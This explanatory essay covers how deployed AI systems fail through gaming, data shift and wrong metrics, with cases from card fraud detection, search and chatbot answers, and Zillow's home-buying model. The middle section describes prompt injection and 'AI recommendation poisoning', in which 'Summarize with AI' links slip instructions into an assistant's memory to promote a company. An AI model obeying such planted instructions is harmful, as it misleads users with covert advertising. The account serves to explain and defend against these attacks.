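# How deployed AI systems fail: gaming, shifting data and the wrong metric

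## How a deployed model is trained, used and watched

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns a number or a category. A model is deployed when an organisation starts to rely on it for real decisions. Hospitals use models to identify patients who may be getting worse, shops use them to decide how much stock to order, and social networks use them to choose which advertisements a person sees. Much of the harm these systems do happens in a few recurring ways: people game the model, the data change faster than the operator retrains it, or the operator optimises a number that rewards the wrong result.

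A model that flags card fraud is a convenient example because the question is easy to state (did the cardholder make this payment?) and people who run such models have described them in detail. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system inspired by the one their industrial partner used every day. In a conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, trains and checks its own.

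### From past payments to a score

Training starts with a table of past payments. Each row lists a payment's features, which are the facts the model may use. Manapat's examples include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, and how many of the card's payments were declined in the previous day. Other features compare a purchase with the cardholder's own habits, such as average weekly spending, so a payment can stand out even if it looks normal on its own. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's article from about 2023, the company's model uses more than 1,000 features and makes a decision in under 100 milliseconds.

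Each row also needs a label, the answer the model should have given. Stripe's label records whether the payment later led to a chargeback for fraud, where the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller.

A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the training objective, which measures how poorly the model's scores fit the labels. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is the logarithmic loss. Let y be 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment, and let p be the model's estimated probability of fraud. The loss on that payment is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. A fraud rated at 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total and one rated at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so correcting confident mistakes reduces the total most. The formula does not include the size of the payment or the effect on a customer whose card is refused.

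### Threshold, sensitivity and precision

The operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold. In Manapat's example, the system blocks every payment that scores above 50. Sensitivity and precision measure how well the threshold works. Sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of true frauds that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are true frauds.

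The counts below are invented, but two of the proportions come from Stripe's article: about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of genuine payments. The figure of 800 frauds caught is an assumption.

| Invented example | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
| Let through | 200 | 998,001 | 998,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

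Sensitivity here is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is 800 out of 1,799, or 44%, so more than half of the people the system turns away did nothing wrong, even though it blocks only one genuine payment in a thousand. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide, because a system that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than this one.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers cards issued in the European Economic Area and includes payments in shops. Fraud made up 0.033% of the value of these card payments in 2024 and roughly 0.015% of their number. If only 0.015% of the invented system's payments were fraudulent and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 120 frauds per million payments and still block about 1,000 genuine ones. Its precision would drop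 to about 11% without any change to the model.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers sensitivity. How high to set it depends partly on the staff who check the alerts. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, the model scores payments that have already gone through and passes the most suspicious to investigators, who telephone the cardholders. The investigators can make a limited number of calls a day, and they may start to ignore alerts if too many prove false. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judged a model by the frauds it found within that daily limit.

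### Waiting for the ground truth

Ground truth, the correct answer for each payment, arrives slowly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay at one bank, which had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Some answers take far longer, because cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and in some cases 540, according to the payments company Adyen.

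An operator cannot wait that long to label every payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reported that operators instead count undisputed payments as genuine after a set time, for example a month, and then add them to the training data. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder missed is therefore labelled as genuine. Investigators provide labels much sooner, but they check few payments, and only on cards that the model has already flagged as suspicious.

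Retraining means fitting the model again on newer labelled data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described a daily update. *SR-Fraud* (2026), an experiment on payment data, retrained its conventional comparison model monthly, with a lag of two cycles for labels to mature. The main delay is usually the wait for labels rather than computing time, which Stripe had cut to under two hours per training run. In Manapat's example, engineers who build a model on 31 December train it on payments from January to September, validate it (test it on payments kept out of training) on those from October, and leave the last 60 days unused, so the newest data behind the model is already two months old when it enters service.

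When a system blocks a payment outright, nobody ever learns whether it was fraudulent, however long they wait. Manapat described engineers who repeat the same procedure a year later, with the same features and algorithm, and get a much worse model. He attributed the size of the drop to the earlier model, which had removed from the data most of the frauds it could recognise, though he accepted that fraudsters also adapt. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions alter the data that its operator later uses to judge or retrain it. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured performance is biased if the delay in learning the answer depends on the model's decision or on the answer itself, and merely out of date if it depends on neither.

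Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of risky payments through. In Manapat's invented figures, 100,000 payments score above 50 and the system lets 5% of them proceed. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, which gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds scored below it and went through, so sensitivity is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Each payment let through from above the threshold also gets a weight of 20 when the model is retrained. A refined version lets more payments through near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. The method costs money because the company accepts some fraud in exchange for the information.

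### Objective, metric and target outcome

Managers track a business metric rather than the training objective, which is a formula that only engineers look at. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a page for prospective customers, lists fraud rate, false positive rate, chargeback rate and approval rate, and warns that improving one of them alone tends to worsen the rest. A company could lower its chargeback rate by refusing every payment that looks even slightly risky, but it would turn away many honest customers. Careful operators therefore pair the main metric with a guardrail metric, which must not get worse while the main one improves.

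The target outcome is what the operator wants to happen: thieves do not get the money, and honest people can pay. The logarithmic loss and the chargeback rate are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the target, and they can differ greatly from it. Stripe's *Issuing disputes* explains that Visa and Mastercard count a payment as fraud only if the cardholder denies taking part in it. Someone who was tricked into paying did take part, and should file the dispute under a different reason. In the training data for a model that predicts fraud chargebacks, every such payment would therefore be labelled "good". People could keep losing their savings to swindlers even if the model fit its labels perfectly and the fraud rate fell.

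### What an A/B test measures

Operators often run an A/B test before replacing one version of a system with another. They give randomly chosen users different versions and compare the users' measured behaviour. Random choice makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. Suppose an online shop keeps the threshold at 50 for half of its customers and raises it to 70 for the other half. After two weeks, it can say with some confidence which group completed more purchases.

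The test reveals much less about fraud, because most disputes from those two weeks have yet to arrive. The lenient version's extra sales appear at once, but its extra losses appear months later. The test also misses anything the shop did not record, such as a customer who was refused and never returned after the test ended. An A/B test can reliably show which version changed a particular number over a particular period, but randomisation does not help establish whether that was the right number to measure.

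### Four levels of monitoring

Once the system is live, its operator can watch it at four levels. The easiest to monitor is service health, which covers response times, error messages and whether the servers are up. These figures reveal an outage within seconds, but they don't measure the quality of decisions, so a model that approves every fraudulent transaction in 60 milliseconds would still appear healthy.

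Input monitoring compares today's incoming payments with those in the training data. A sudden rise in missing addresses suggests a broken data feed, while a surge of purchases from a new country suggests distribution shift, the general name for any difference between training data and current data. The main advantage of input monitoring is that it needs no labels. But many shifts are harmless, and the most dangerous kind, where the right answer for a given sort of payment changes, can leave the inputs looking the same.

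With output monitoring, the operator tracks the model's scores and the share of payments blocked. If that share doubles overnight, something has changed. If it stays level, the system may be working, or it may be blocking the same share of payments but choosing the wrong ones. Some tools try to estimate performance before the labels come in. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) names confidence-based performance estimation as the main open-source method of this type. Its estimates are only as reliable as the model's own confidence, which a change in the world may have made inaccurate.

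Outcome monitoring checks what happened to the people affected, including who lost money, whom the system turned away without cause and what happened to them afterwards. Operators can learn whether they reached the target outcome only at this level. It is also the slowest and most expensive level, and its data are incomplete because blocked payments leave no result to check and many wronged customers never complain.

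In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) divided the field differently, into six categories that also cover security and legal compliance. But the difficulties they collected from workshops and published research are much the same. Ground truth after deployment is often late, expensive or missing, and drift is hard to detect. Practitioners also named Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it, and the streetlight effect, that people tend to search where data are easy to get. The streetlight effect partly explains why dashboards fill up with measures of service health and monitoring can miss harm.

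### How the fraud system fails

A thief games the system by keeping each purchase on a stolen card small and ordinary enough to score below the threshold. Distribution shift causes harm when buying habits or methods of theft change but the operator still uses a model fitted to payments from months ago. The wrong metric causes harm when the chargeback rate is low only because the system refuses every slightly risky payment, including honest ones, or because the victims' losses aren't counted as fraud.

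These failures often occur together. European law now requires strong customer authentication for many payments, typically a second proof of identity such as a code on the payer's phone. The EBA (2025) credited the rule with reducing fraud, but reported that criminals had responded by seeking out exempt payments and by manipulating legitimate users into approving fraudulent ones. Both tactics are forms of gaming, and manipulation also shifts the data, because the payment now comes from the real customer's own device. If the customer pays by card, the card networks' definition of fraud excludes the loss, so the fraud label misses it. The EBA's joint report with the ECB found that manipulation of the payer made up more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, while most card fraud still involved criminals who placed the order themselves.

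### Language models and agents

Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. When an operator connects it to tools, it becomes an agent that can issue a refund, change the email address on an account or place an order, and a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. Rao and colleagues noted that an agent may produce different results when given the same task twice, and that the extra tools and components give attackers more to target.

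Researchers have already tried such agents on payment decisions. *SR-Fraud* tested one that chose among a few fixed actions for each payment, alongside a conventional model that gave each payment a continuous score. The researchers could set the model's blocking threshold at any score, and they chose one that blocked 5% of payments. An operator who finds the agent too strict has no such threshold to adjust.

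## Search rankings and AI answers that publishers can influence

Website owners can influence a search engine or chatbot more easily than a thief can get a payment past a fraud check, because the thief has to guess which signals the model uses. The owners write the material that the search engine or chatbot uses to judge them, and they can change it and look up the result as often as they like. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web pages so that they appear higher in search results. Much of it is useful, such as giving a page a clear title. The part that search companies call spam is gaming, because it raises a page's score in the ranking system without making the page better for the person searching.

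### From link spam to expired domains

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners repeated popular words. In the late 1990s Google's founders added links between pages as a second proxy for quality. A link counted roughly as a recommendation, and it counted for more if many other pages linked to the page it came from. This worked well while people linked to pages without trying to influence rankings. Once a high ranking was worth money, site owners began to buy and swap links, post them in comments on other people's sites, and build websites only to link elsewhere.

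Google's current spam policies forbid all of this, along with hidden text (such as white words on a white background) and cloaking, in which a site shows the search engine one page and human visitors another. In March 2024, Google (2024) added three more practices. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address to exploit its reputation, as when a casino promoter takes over the address of a former elementary school. Site reputation abuse means placing outside material on a respected site to benefit from that site's reputation. Scaled content abuse means producing large numbers of nearly worthless pages to attract search traffic, with or without AI. The first two show a shift from buying links to buying or renting established sites, which becomes worthwhile when a ranking system favors such sites.

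### How a chatbot builds an answer from the web

A language model without web access can answer only from what it learned in training, which may have ended months earlier. Operators therefore connect it to a search tool. Products differ in the details, but the usual order of work is this:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search index returns a ranked list of pages.
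3. Software picks out passages from a few of those pages.
4. It places the passages in the model's context, the text that the model works from, next to the user's question and the operator's instructions.
5. The model writes an answer that fits all this text, usually with links to some of the pages.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes its answer using pages retrieved by a search. Publishers can influence these answers by getting a page into the ranked list, writing passages that are easy to extract, or choosing words that influence what the model writes. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO, a term Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced in *GEO* (2023). They found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page made it more visible in generated answers, while the older tactic of repeating keywords did little.

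None of the five steps establishes that a passage is true. The model can compare passages with one another and with what it learned in training, which helps protect against false claims on well-covered subjects. If forty pages agree about Plato's main ideas and one disagrees, the odd page will probably have little effect. But if only one page addresses an obscure question, the search returns that page, the model has nothing to compare it with, and the answer repeats it. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, made a similar distinction in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He said AI answers are good on common knowledge but much less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news.

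### One invented article

Germain had tested this in February 2026. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which has few readers. It ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs, in a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others listed were a mix of real reporters, who had given permission, and people he had made up. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the claim appeared within 24 hours in Google's Gemini app, in the AI Overviews above Google's search results, and in ChatGPT. Google's two products copied the text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

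Gizmodo suggested that the companies were feeding unvetted web pages into their models. The speed of the result makes search a likelier route than training, since companies do not normally retrain and release a large model within a day. This also makes Claude's result hard to interpret, because Claude may have treated the page as unreliable or its search may not have returned the page yet. Gizmodo left both possibilities open.

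When Gizmodo repeated the question later, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it said the story came from a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. By then, news coverage had also explained the hoax, so the better answers may reflect better evidence on this one question rather than a general fix. Germain had written a second false article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When a Scientific American interviewer asked Google about them while talking to him, the AI Overview described two of his invented officers as real.

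A rival's failed attempt suggests how quickly a topic nobody has written about can fill up. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thought the main reason was that his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC report had called it false. If he is right, debunking a claim can strengthen it by adding another page where the name and the title appear together. The evidence is a single anecdote, and Germain could not remember which company's chatbot she had used.

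The hot dog example was harmless, but Germain also found commercial cases. One maker of cannabis sweets had got AI answers to falsely describe its products as free from side effects. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, and about the best firms for holding gold in an American retirement account, came from press releases promoting the firms that ranked highly. People have planted such material in search results for years, but there the reader can see that the praise comes from the company's own website and discount it. A chatbot may restate the praise in neutral prose, so the reader has to open the source to learn who wrote it.

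### How far one page moves a recommendation

Germain's test shows that the method can work, but gives little evidence of how often it does. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* describes a more controlled experiment by Fractl, a digital marketing agency. Fractl invented a company with no website, customers or history, and put it into simulated search results next to five real competitors. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two did so less often or added caveats. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently identified the company as unverifiable and explained why it was leaving it out.

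Fractl supplied the search results itself, so the experiment didn't test whether a publisher could get a false page into the ranked list. The high rates describe what happens once a false page is there, and the chance of that in a live search could be far lower. Still, for most of these models, appearing in the search results was nearly enough to get a company recommended, even with five real companies to choose from. The contrast with Claude Fable 5 suggests that this weakness isn't a permanent part of the method.

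Claims about exact rank need more caution. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai recruited 600 volunteers to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search tools a dozen questions. The 2,961 responses differed widely in which brands they listed, how many, and in what order, the trade publication Communicate reported. The volunteers chose their own wording, which could explain part of the variation, but Fractl asked identical questions twice and saw roughly half the recommended brands change on several major platforms. Neither study was peer-reviewed, but both imply that a company learns almost nothing if it rewrites its page, asks a chatbot one question and finds itself second instead of fifth. To measure the effect of the rewrite, it would have to repeat the question many times with each version of the page and compare how often its name came up.

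### Instructions in the "Summarize with AI" button

A publisher can also give the assistant instructions instead of trying to persuade it. Prompt injection means putting instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user or operator. This is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as words in its context. For example, a web page about saucepans can include a sentence telling any AI that reads it to recommend one brand, and the model may do so.

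In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning, whose effects can outlast the conversation. Many assistants now have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one chat to the next. Most also accept links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some companies had put such links behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked one got a summary, but the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. An assistant that saved this instruction could treat it as the user's own preference weeks later.

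Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind (the report gives both "over 50" and 50), from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, including health and financial services and a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were designed to insert whole passages of advertising copy into the AI's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertised such tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

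Microsoft's report is good evidence that ordinary companies consider the trick worth trying, but weak evidence about harm. Its figures count attempts and do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft noted that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The damage it described, such as a business losing its reserves on a cryptocurrency platform, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells the security products it recommends for finding these links.

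One of Microsoft's safeguards separates the user's instructions from outside content, so that a model can treat a command on a web page as text rather than as an instruction. This helps less when a link fills in the question, because the command then arrives through the user's own input box. Filters that look for suspicious wording may catch it, and users can inspect and delete what their assistant has stored. Few will think to do so, since the summary they asked for arrived as expected.

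### Fake shops in shopping answers

In September 2026, Podqi and Gauge, a firm that analyses AI search, tested the shopping advice that AI services give. Podqi is an American company that sells brands protection against counterfeits, so it has a commercial interest in finding fakes. The researchers put the same prepared questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the questions included which websites are best for buying a brand, whether it ships internationally, and what its regional websites are. Each service gave 2,265 answers, for a total of 6,795.

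| Podqi's test, September 2026 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity: answers with a risky site | 15% |
| ChatGPT: answers with a risky site | 8% |
| Gemini: answers with a risky site | 4% |
| All three services together | about 9% |

Podqi examined 4,437 web domains and classed 718 as risky. Of these, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). An inactive site cannot take anyone's money today, but a fraudster could later register the lapsed address and benefit from the chatbot's recommendation, which would be a form of expired domain abuse.

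An answer also counted as risky if it named a risky site to warn against it. Of the answers that named a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. About one in twenty of all answers in the test therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of its risky answers, while Perplexity and Gemini together did so in about 3% of theirs, as calculated from the rounded figures.

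Errors were most common where reliable pages are scarce. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites in 16% of answers, the highest rate of the five kinds of question. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reported that the services sometimes named regional shops for brands that had none, and that Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about smaller ones. This is the pattern one would expect from Germain's test, because a brand with no Dutch shop has no genuine page to compete with a false one when someone asks where that shop is.

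A gap can also open suddenly. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, absorbed it, so the official website disappeared while people kept searching for the name. TechSpot's *PSA* described cloned shops that replaced it, took orders and card details, and delivered nothing. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found links to them in ChatGPT's shopping results. This failure combined gaming with distribution shift, because the right answer to "where can I buy these bags?" had changed and the fraudsters adapted before the search system did. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suspected that misleading content had poisoned the model's data. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which fits an error in the search step better than one in the model's training.

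Google responded to the Podqi study by pointing out that Gemini provides source links users can follow to check its answers, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Following the links is a reasonable way to check a factual claim, but it helps less with a shopping answer, because the link leads to the fake shop, which is a convincing copy of the real one. A safer check is to start from the brand's main website and look for the regional shop there.

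The number of people who lost money is unknown. Podqi used prepared questions, not records of real conversations, and did not count clicks or purchases. The services' own records might not show the losses either, because the fraud happens on other websites. The 9% is also an average of a rate that was changing quickly: the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds, both in the same month.

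### Google's change of wording

In May 2026, three months after Germain's test, Google extended its definition of spam. Schwartz compares the old and new versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old one covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating the search system into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dated the change to 15 May and noted that it introduced no new rules. Google said it wanted to make clear that the existing rules covered all of Search.

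Under those rules, automated systems and human reviewers can lower an offending site's ranking or remove it from the results. Once Google has identified the site, that should help with AI answers, which draw on search results. But Germain's page took effect within a day, and a later penalty cannot undo the answers people have already read. Google's policy also doesn't govern what ChatGPT or Perplexity retrieves.

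### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters studied mathematically whether an operator could plan for gaming in advance. They treated the problem as a two-move game. The operator first announces a decision rule. Each person, knowing the rule, then decides whether to spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. The change affects the rule's inputs but not what the person really is. An operator who expects this will choose a different rule from one who assumes people won't change their features.

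Suppose, in an invented example, that a search engine lists every shop whose quality score reaches a threshold t, and that the shops it ought to list are those with a true score of 10 or more. Being listed is worth 6 to a shop. Each point of artificial improvement costs 2. A shop with true score x below the threshold must buy t − x points, so it pays if 2(t − x) is no more than 6, which means that any shop within 3 points will pay to cross. (A shop that would only break even is assumed to pay.)

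| True score | Should be listed? | Threshold 10 | Threshold 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Stays out | Stays out |
| 8 | No | Pays 4, listed | Stays out |
| 10 | Yes | Listed free | Pays 6, listed |
| 12 | Yes | Listed free | Pays 2, listed |
| 14 | Yes | Listed free | Listed free |

With the threshold at 10, the shop with a true score of 8 pays to inflate its score and gets listed. Raising the threshold to 13 makes the operator's accuracy perfect, because a shop now needs a true score of at least 10 to reach it, and no undeserving shop spends anything. But two honest shops that used to be listed for free now have to pay to inflate their scores, and the one with a true score of 10 spends the entire value of its listing.

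Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt named this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), defining it as the average amount that deserving people must spend to be accepted. In the example, it rises from 0 to 8/3, or about 2.7, per deserving shop. The paper proved that, in its model, any gain the operator makes by tightening its rule against gaming comes with a higher social burden. An operator that tracked only its own accuracy would see the gain but not the burden, which falls on other people.

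The result also depends on everyone facing the same cost. If a small family shop with a true score of 10 faces a cost of 3 per point, reaching the threshold of 13 would cost it 9, so it stays out although it deserves a place. A practised spammer with a cost of only 1 per point can get in for 5, even though its true score of 8 doesn't merit a place. Free tools such as CiteMET lower the cost of gaming. If it fell to 1 per point for everyone, shops would cross from up to 6 points away, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to 16 to admit only the shops that deserve a place.

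Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple form, as they do in the example. They also proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule can be computationally intractable when costs are arbitrary. In practice, search companies face further difficulties. They don't know what each publisher pays, and a ranking has few top places, so an honest shop may have to spend more just because its rivals do. The basic reasoning still applies beyond search, to customers who bargain with an AI shopkeeper and to fraudsters who reword an advertisement until it passes review.

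### Telling improvement from gaming

In the model, effort changes only appearances, but people who work in SEO can fairly reply that much of their work also improves the site or the business. A shop that wants a higher position may correct its opening hours, speed up its pages, or publish the delivery costs that customers kept asking about. The ranking system then rewards a real improvement, and the money spent to cross the threshold isn't wasted. If the shop in the invented example, with a true score of 8, spent its 4 on raising that score to 10, the listing would be correct and nobody would need to raise the threshold.

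Google's policies try to separate manipulation from legitimate changes by their purpose and their value to users. Text hidden solely to influence the search engine breaks the rules, but sections that unfold when a reader clicks on them and text meant for the screen readers that blind people use are allowed. Paid links are acceptable if the site labels them so that they carry no weight in the ranking. Purpose is hard to observe, though, and most publishers want both readers and a high ranking. A more practical test is whether the change would still be worth making if no ranking system read the page. Adding correct opening hours passes this test. White text on a white background fails, as does an instruction telling an AI assistant to remember the company as authoritative.

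The techniques that Aggarwal and colleagues found effective are harder to classify as improvement or gaming. Adding a statistic makes a page more useful if the statistic is true and relevant, but an invented one may raise the page's visibility just as much, because a model that reads only the passage cannot check it. A firm that ranks itself first among the "ten best accounting programs" on its own website could be making an honest comparison, and could even be right. To tell whether a change is an improvement, one has to know how it affects what the reader cares about. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows formally that an operator designing a rule to reward improvement has to know which features cause the target outcome and which merely accompany it. For instance, old, well-linked websites tend to be reliable, but a publisher does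 not become more reliable by buying an old web address.

Google sometimes uses human reviewers when a rule cannot settle a case. For outside material on a respected site, they consider who wrote it, whether the host exercises editorial control, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. They would probably accept a newspaper's coupon section that names the responsible editor and sits within the paper's own pages, but would probably act against an unsigned article, copied from a marketplace, that promotes cannabis oil on a business publication's site. No single factor decides a case, and Google says such reviews are rare. A chatbot that reads a few pages to answer a shopper's question has to make the same judgement in seconds.

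## Zillow's home offers and Uber's surge prices

People who sold houses to Zillow, the American property website, could profit from errors in its pricing model by accepting offers that were too high and refusing the rest. They didn't have to change or hide anything, whereas publishers who game a search engine have to change their pages. Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington did alter the data that set their fares.

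### How Zillow Offers bought houses

Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a house's value, since 2006. With Zillow Offers, the company began to buy houses itself. It made owners cash offers, repaired the houses it bought, and listed them, hoping to sell them for more. Companies that do this are known as iBuyers, and Zillow's main rivals were Opendoor, Offerpad and RedfinNow. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) reports that iBuyers use automated valuation models to make offers within hours, while a listed house in the cities where they operated took about 90 days to sell.

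The offer had to allow for repairs, agents' commissions, taxes, upkeep and interest on the money Zillow borrowed. It also depended on a forecast of the house's price when Zillow resold it. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and about three-quarters within six. The iBuyers earned a gross return of roughly 5% on the price, plus a fee similar to or slightly higher than an estate agent's. A modest valuation error can wipe out that return, which is about $15,000 on a $300,000 house.

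Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the US securities regulator, put the Zestimate's median error at 2.65% for houses on the market and 7.26% for others. Access to the asking price probably explains much of the difference. The larger figure may be more relevant here, because many people who sell to an iBuyer never list their house. Half of the errors for unlisted houses were larger than 7.26%, which is about $21,800 on a $300,000 house. These figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of Zillow's offers, which were based on more than the Zestimate.

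### From rapid growth to closure

Zillow stopped buying houses early in the pandemic and had resumed in all its markets by August 2020. It then grew quickly. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. On 18 October the company announced that it would sign no more purchase contracts that year, citing a shortage of renovation capacity as a reason. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), news broke two weeks later that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

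The next day, 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce, or 2,000 jobs according to The Real Deal (2022). It had lowered the value of its houses in its accounts by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to take over. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

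The annual report gives the results for the whole segment, which also includes a small title and escrow business. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Zillow's Homes segment | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $320,500 | $387,600 |
| Loss before tax | $320 million | $881 million |
| Loss per house sold | about $60,000 | about $57,000 |

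Write-downs for 2021 came to $407.9 million, or a little under half of that year's loss. The rest included staff, marketing, interest and the cost of shutting down. Zillow had lost about as much per house in 2020, before the large write-downs. Selling nearly three times as many houses should have spread the fixed costs and reduced the loss on each one, but overpaying used up most of the benefit. (The Real Deal's lower figure, about $25,000 lost per house before interest, evidently leaves out many of the segment's overheads.)

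### Why a fair estimate can lose money

Adverse selection happens when the better-informed side of a deal accepts mainly the offers that are bad for the other side. This can hurt a house buyer even if its pricing model is right on average.

Suppose every house in a town is worth $300,000 and the owners know it. A company's model estimates $280,000, $300,000 or $320,000 equally often, so its average error is zero. If the company offers what the model estimates, owners refuse $280,000 and accept the two higher offers, assuming they are willing to break even. The company pays $310,000 on average, so it overpays by an average of $10,000 a house.

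Subtracting a safety margin from each estimate cannot make the business profitable while every owner insists on the full value. If the company takes off $15,000, it offers $265,000, $285,000 or $305,000. Owners accept only the highest offer, and the company still loses $5,000 on every purchase. With a margin of $20,000 it would break even on the few houses it bought, and with anything larger it would buy none.

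iBuyers can make money because some owners will take less in return for a quick sale. Someone starting a job in another city may prefer $285,000 this month to $300,000 in the spring. The table leaves out repairs and all other costs.

| Value of a quick sale to the owner | Size of the model's errors | Margin | Offers accepted | Company's result per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | None | $300,000 and $320,000 | −$10,000 |
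| Nothing | $20,000 | $15,000 | $305,000 | −$5,000 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $285,000 and $305,000 | +$5,000 |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $305,000 | −$5,000 |
| $15,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $285,000 and $325,000 | −$5,000 |

The profit disappears if a quick sale becomes less valuable to owners or if the model's errors grow. Neither change makes the model biased, so an engineer who tested it on every house in town would find an average error of zero in all five rows. The harmful errors are concentrated in the houses the company buys.

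A related problem, the winner's curse, can occur even if the owner knows nothing about the house's value. Suppose two companies use equally good but independent models with the same three possible estimates, and the owner sells to the higher bidder. Of the nine equally likely pairs of estimates, five have $320,000 as the higher figure, three have $300,000 and one has $280,000. The winner pays about $308,900 on average for a $300,000 house, even though neither model is biased. Economists first worried about this in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the most.

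### What iBuyers' purchases reveal

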